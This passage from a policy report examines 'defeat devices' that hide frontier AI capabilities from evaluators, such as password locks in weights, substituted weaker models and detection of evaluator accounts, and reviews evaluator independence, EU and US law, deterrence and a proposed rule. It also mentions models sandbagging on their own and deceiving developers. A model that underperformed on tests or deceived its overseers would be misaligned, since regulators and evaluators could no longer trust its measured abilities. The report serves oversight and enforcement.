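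Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and take serious concerns to the company's board or a similar body. If that fails, they would eventually want those concerns to go to a government agency.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set common terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for five things:

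- evaluators that no frontier AI company owns, governs or pays according to the result;
- several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to report disagreements;
- publication of methods and findings, with redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

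The letter cites the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, as an example of such terms. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early. Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist item covers whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

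*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these rules are weaker than ordinary practice in scientific publishing. The employment question misses people who have just left a company or are about to join it, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also objects that the rule on control covers only the developer under evaluation, so a rival could control the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not disqualify it. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

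People involved in the forum responded to the first part of this critique by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which became the subject of the second part. Some of the gaps are smaller in practice than on paper. Bak-Coleman learned about the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. The forum's letter also rules out ownership or governance by any frontier company, including rivals, though it might still allow a minority stake like Anthropic's.

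Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has an incentive to go easy on the company, and disclosing that hope does not remove the incentive. The letter's signatories want protection from retaliation, but a company can let an agreement expire without giving a reason.

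## Law, penalties and deterrence

No AI law in force in the European Union or the United States bans defeat devices by name. A developer that inserted one could still break other laws, depending on whom it deceived and what it told them. The EU has stronger powers to investigate models, while US law mostly punishes false statements about them.

### The EU's power to demand a model

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with large cyberattacks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

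The European Commission can first demand documents and information. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, its AI Office can then evaluate the model if these are not enough to check compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access for an evaluation, including to the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and everything the company's own employees can reach. The company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also order the company to turn off any logging that would record the tests.

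In principle, evaluators with these powers could use nearly every method that has recovered hidden abilities in research models. But they would be testing openly, because a request for access has to state its purpose and reasons. Even if logging is turned off so that the company cannot study the tests afterwards, a defeat device could still detect the evaluator's account and change the model's behaviour immediately. The AI Office would also have to use the public product as an ordinary customer to check for such a device.

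Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it for intentional or negligent conduct, so it does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Three of the grounds could apply to a defeat device:

- supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission has asked for it;
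- failing to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation;
- breaching the Act's other duties, including the duty to assess systemic risks.

A company that sent the AI Office a weaker model under the same name would not have given access to the model in question. A password lock in the weights is a harder case, because the evaluators would have the right file. The Commission could argue that the lock is a technical constraint that impedes the evaluation, but no court has ruled on this.

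Article 101 does not mention deceiving a private evaluator such as METR. The Commission would have to argue that a company that rigged an outside test and then relied on the result had not properly assessed the model's risks. That argument seems strong if the company knew the true score.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding, before it reaches a final decision. It has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the conduct ends if it is continuous. Volkswagen's software went undetected for about six years, but under this rule the time limit would probably not have expired for a device still in use.

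A Commission official said the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### What the EU's code of practice adds

According to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, to try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model, and to minimise the risk of sandbagging. The code's glossary treats sandbagging as something a model does, and the chapter does not discuss companies causing it. But a signatory that trained a model to underperform would clearly be breaking its commitments under the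 code.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activity, its standing instructions, relevant training data, earlier test results and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission.

One of the exemptions lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on a set of quick benchmarks, so a defeat device that lowered those scores could help a company avoid outside testing. The company must also know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. A company hiding a stronger ability would fail that condition, but the AI Office would have to look beyond the scores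 to find out.

The code also requires something close to the list that carmakers give the EPA. Signatories must keep a detailed description of how the model fits into the surrounding software and of every safety measure they have added. They must keep it for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request. But they do not have to state what triggers each measure or how it affects test scores.

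### State laws against false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

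A large developer that used a defeat device would probably break this rule at release, when it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The summary would be misleading if it presented a rigged score as the model's real ability. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the company might argue that the people who wrote the summary believed the score. Inserting the device does not by itself break the rule, because it is not a statement. Nor does giving a weakened model to an evaluator, which the law does not count as deployment.

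An evaluator could close much of this gap by asking the developer for a signed statement before testing begins. The developer would declare that the model contains no undisclosed feature that lowers its performance, and that no stronger version is in use. A developer that had inserted a defeat device would then have to either refuse to sign or make a specific false statement.

Penalties under SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The amendments that lowered the maximum also added the good-faith exemption.

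New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same ban. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and gives private citizens no right to sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California's law notes that the amendment lowered these limits from $10 million and $30 million. Legislators also dropped a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

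California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York treat a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident in some circumstances, but neither has an equivalent rule for a developer that uses a model to deceive an evaluator.

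### Fraud and false statements under federal law

General criminal law may pose a greater threat to a dishonest developer than any of these AI laws. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States and commit wire fraud, as well as to violate the Clean Air Act.

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government about a material fact or conceal one "by any trick, scheme, or device". The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. This would cover lies to the government's own AI testing centre, even though companies work with it voluntarily. Courts have generally required a legal duty to disclose to punish concealment alone, and a voluntary test may not create one. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if someone at the company had falsely said in writing that the checkpoint it submitted was the one it planned to release.

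Lying to a private evaluator is harder to prosecute. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, but it requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and a nonprofit that tests a weakened model usually loses neither. Prosecutors would have to find other victims, such as a business that bought the model because of a favourable safety report. Investors could also be victims, since securities law forbids material lies in the sale of shares, even in private companies.

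The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to consumers, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has several proposals before it but has not passed a general law on frontier AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Whether those audits could find a defeat device would depend on the auditors' access and the penalty for misleading them.

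A second proposal, the FRONTIER Act, appeared in July. Restrepo (2026) says in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

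Another draft, from a House Democrat, would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Whether the fines would deter

Suppose that a developer would gain $2 billion by hiding a capability and has a 10% chance of being caught. These figures are invented. If G is the gain, p the chance of being caught and L the total loss on being caught, then cheating doesn't pay on average when:

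p × L > G

With p = 0.1 and G = $2 billion, L must exceed $20 billion. The loss includes fines, damages, lost business and any part of the gain the company must give up. If it had to give up the whole $2 billion, the other losses would need to exceed $18 billion.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 20,000 violations to reach $20 billion. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for each fine alone to deter the company. If the fine is smaller than the gain, it would not be enough to deter the company even if detection were certain.

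| Fine | Maximum in this example | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| RAISE Act from January 2027, one repeat violation | $3 million | None is high enough |
| AI Act, company with $50 billion in turnover | $1.5 billion | None is high enough |
| AI Act, company the size of Alphabet | More than €9 billion | About 20% |
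| Federal criminal fine of twice the gain | $4 billion | More than 50% |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives the figure for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The last row applies a general federal rule that lets a court fine an offender up to twice the gross gain from the crime. Prosecutors would first have to prove the crime and the size of the gain.

Volkswagen's total bill of more than €32 billion would have deterred the company in this example. But much of it was compensation, including payments to car buyers. A developer that hid a dangerous ability from evaluators would still sell customers the full model, so those customers might have no loss to claim for. Large damages would be likely only if someone used the hidden ability to cause harm.

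Other penalties could matter more than fines. If the company with $50 billion in turnover earned a fifth of it in Europe, a six-month ban there would cost it $5 billion in revenue. The threat of prison also affects the decision differently, because managers would have to serve the sentence themselves even if the company would have paid their fines.

A higher chance of detection would deter the company as much as a larger penalty. If the chance of being caught rose from 10% to 50%, the loss needed to deter the company would fall from $20 billion to $4 billion.

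### Protection for employees who report a device

The company's own staff are the people most likely to raise the chance that a defeat device is detected. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

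According to the text in AGORA, a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepared the training examples for a password lock might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations to the government, but they would have to reasonably believe that the device broke a law. A clear ban on defeat devices would make it much easier to show that this belief was reasonable.

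SB 53 lists the recipients to whom employees can make protected disclosures, and evaluators are not on the list. An employee who told an embedded METR researcher about a defeat device, but did not tell the attorney general, could not rely on this part of the law. Legislators could fix this by adding evaluators to the list.

MultiState notes that New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. The code of practice lists non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk.

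Some federal programmes also pay whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government usually receives 15% to 30% of what it recovers. This could apply if a company lied about a model to sell it to a federal agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million to people whose information leads to a successful case.

### A rule modelled on emissions law

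Ferrara argues that AI regulators could borrow four elements of emissions enforcement: mandatory comparisons of test and ordinary behaviour, checks after release, strict liability for engineered defeat devices, and a right for third parties to bring cases. Under strict liability, a regulator does not have to prove intent. Ferrara found in May 2026 that the AI Act and two American frameworks did not require developers to compare test and ordinary behaviour, and left the full legal analysis for later work.

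Ferrara does not draft a rule. One that followed the American emissions rule closely might have five provisions:

1. A developer may not supply or run a model with a concealed condition that lowers its score on a dangerous-capability test. The comparison is with the best score that anyone, including the developer's staff, can get with the same tools and effort.
2. The developer must register every condition it has built into the model or the serving system that changes performance on such a test. Each entry states what the condition responds to, what it changes, whom it affects and why it is necessary. Leaving one out is itself a violation.
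3. A registered condition is lawful if evaluators can see each time it acts and can switch it off. It is also lawful if it weakens the model for everyone, including staff, or if the developer needs it for a short, fixed period to stop an attack.
4. The regulator has to prove only the gap in performance and the missing or false entry. The developer can escape liability by proving that it neither built the condition nor knew about it. Proof of intent raises the penalty.
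5. The regulator may test the model without notice, under any conditions that could reasonably occur in use.

The first provision compares best scores instead of averages so that it also covers key-unlocked devices, which may affect very few requests. It would cover substitution too, because the comparison applies to whatever the developer runs under the model's name.

### Testing the rule on a safety filter

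Claude Fable 5's visible filter for hacking requests creates the kind of gap the first provision describes, because vetted partners get much better results from the same weights. But users see a notice each time the filter acts, so Anthropic does not conceal the cause.

The register entry would only need to state that the filter responds to requests about hacking, passes them to another model, affects the general public but not vetted partners, and exists to prevent misuse. If Anthropic also let evaluators switch the filter off or gave them the unfiltered version, it would meet the third provision.

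Now suppose the filter silently weakened the answers instead, as Anthropic first planned for requests about AI development. If the developer published the policy, the filter would fall outside Ferrara's definition, but it would still break the draft rule because evaluators could not see each time it acted.

### Objections to the rule

Attackers could use a public register to learn which words set off a filter and how to avoid it. The developer could instead file the register confidentially with the regulator and share it with vetted evaluators. California already accepts confidential summaries of some risk assessments, and SB 53 lets companies redact published documents if they keep the originals for five years. A confidential register would still be a target for thieves, so entries should describe what a filter detects without giving its exact settings.

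The objection about ordinary safety training is more serious. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes its behaviour depend on the request, often in ways that nobody could list. Even adding a polite phrase may change an answer. Developers could not follow a rule that required an entry for every such effect, so the draft covers only conditions that they built deliberately and that change the score on a dangerous-capability test. Refusal training would need one entry, and the developer could satisfy the third provision by giving evaluators a helpful-only version of the model. Regulators would also have to set a minimum change in score, such as five percentage points, to exclude random variation.

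Some models underperform although nobody trained them to. Ferrara calls liability for such models a substantive legal problem. Under the draft rule, the developer would have to prove that it did not cause or know about the behaviour. That puts the burden on the party that holds the training records, but proving ignorance is difficult, and an honest company with poor records could lose. A lower penalty for companies that report such behaviour themselves would reduce this unfairness and encourage companies to look for it.

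Intent would be hard to prove even if the company were guilty, which is a good reason not to make liability depend on it. The High Court's reading of emissions law does not require intent. However, strict liability can punish ordinary engineering mistakes. The AI Act takes a middle course by requiring at least negligence. Legislators could set moderate fines without proof of intent and reserve the largest fines and prison for deliberate deception.

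Companies also change their models and serving software every week, sometimes every day, and could not wait for approval each time. The draft rule would not require approval, only that the developer update the register when it added or altered a relevant condition, which it could do as part of releasing the new software. Similarly, the code of practice by Samwald and colleagues already requires a company to finish a new risk assessment before a deliberate change reaches the market if that change materially undermines the case that the model is safe enough.

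Strict liability could also make companies less willing to let outsiders test their models. In the United States they can usually refuse, which removes the risk of being caught cheating on a test. The rule would therefore work best where testing is compulsory, as it was for cars.
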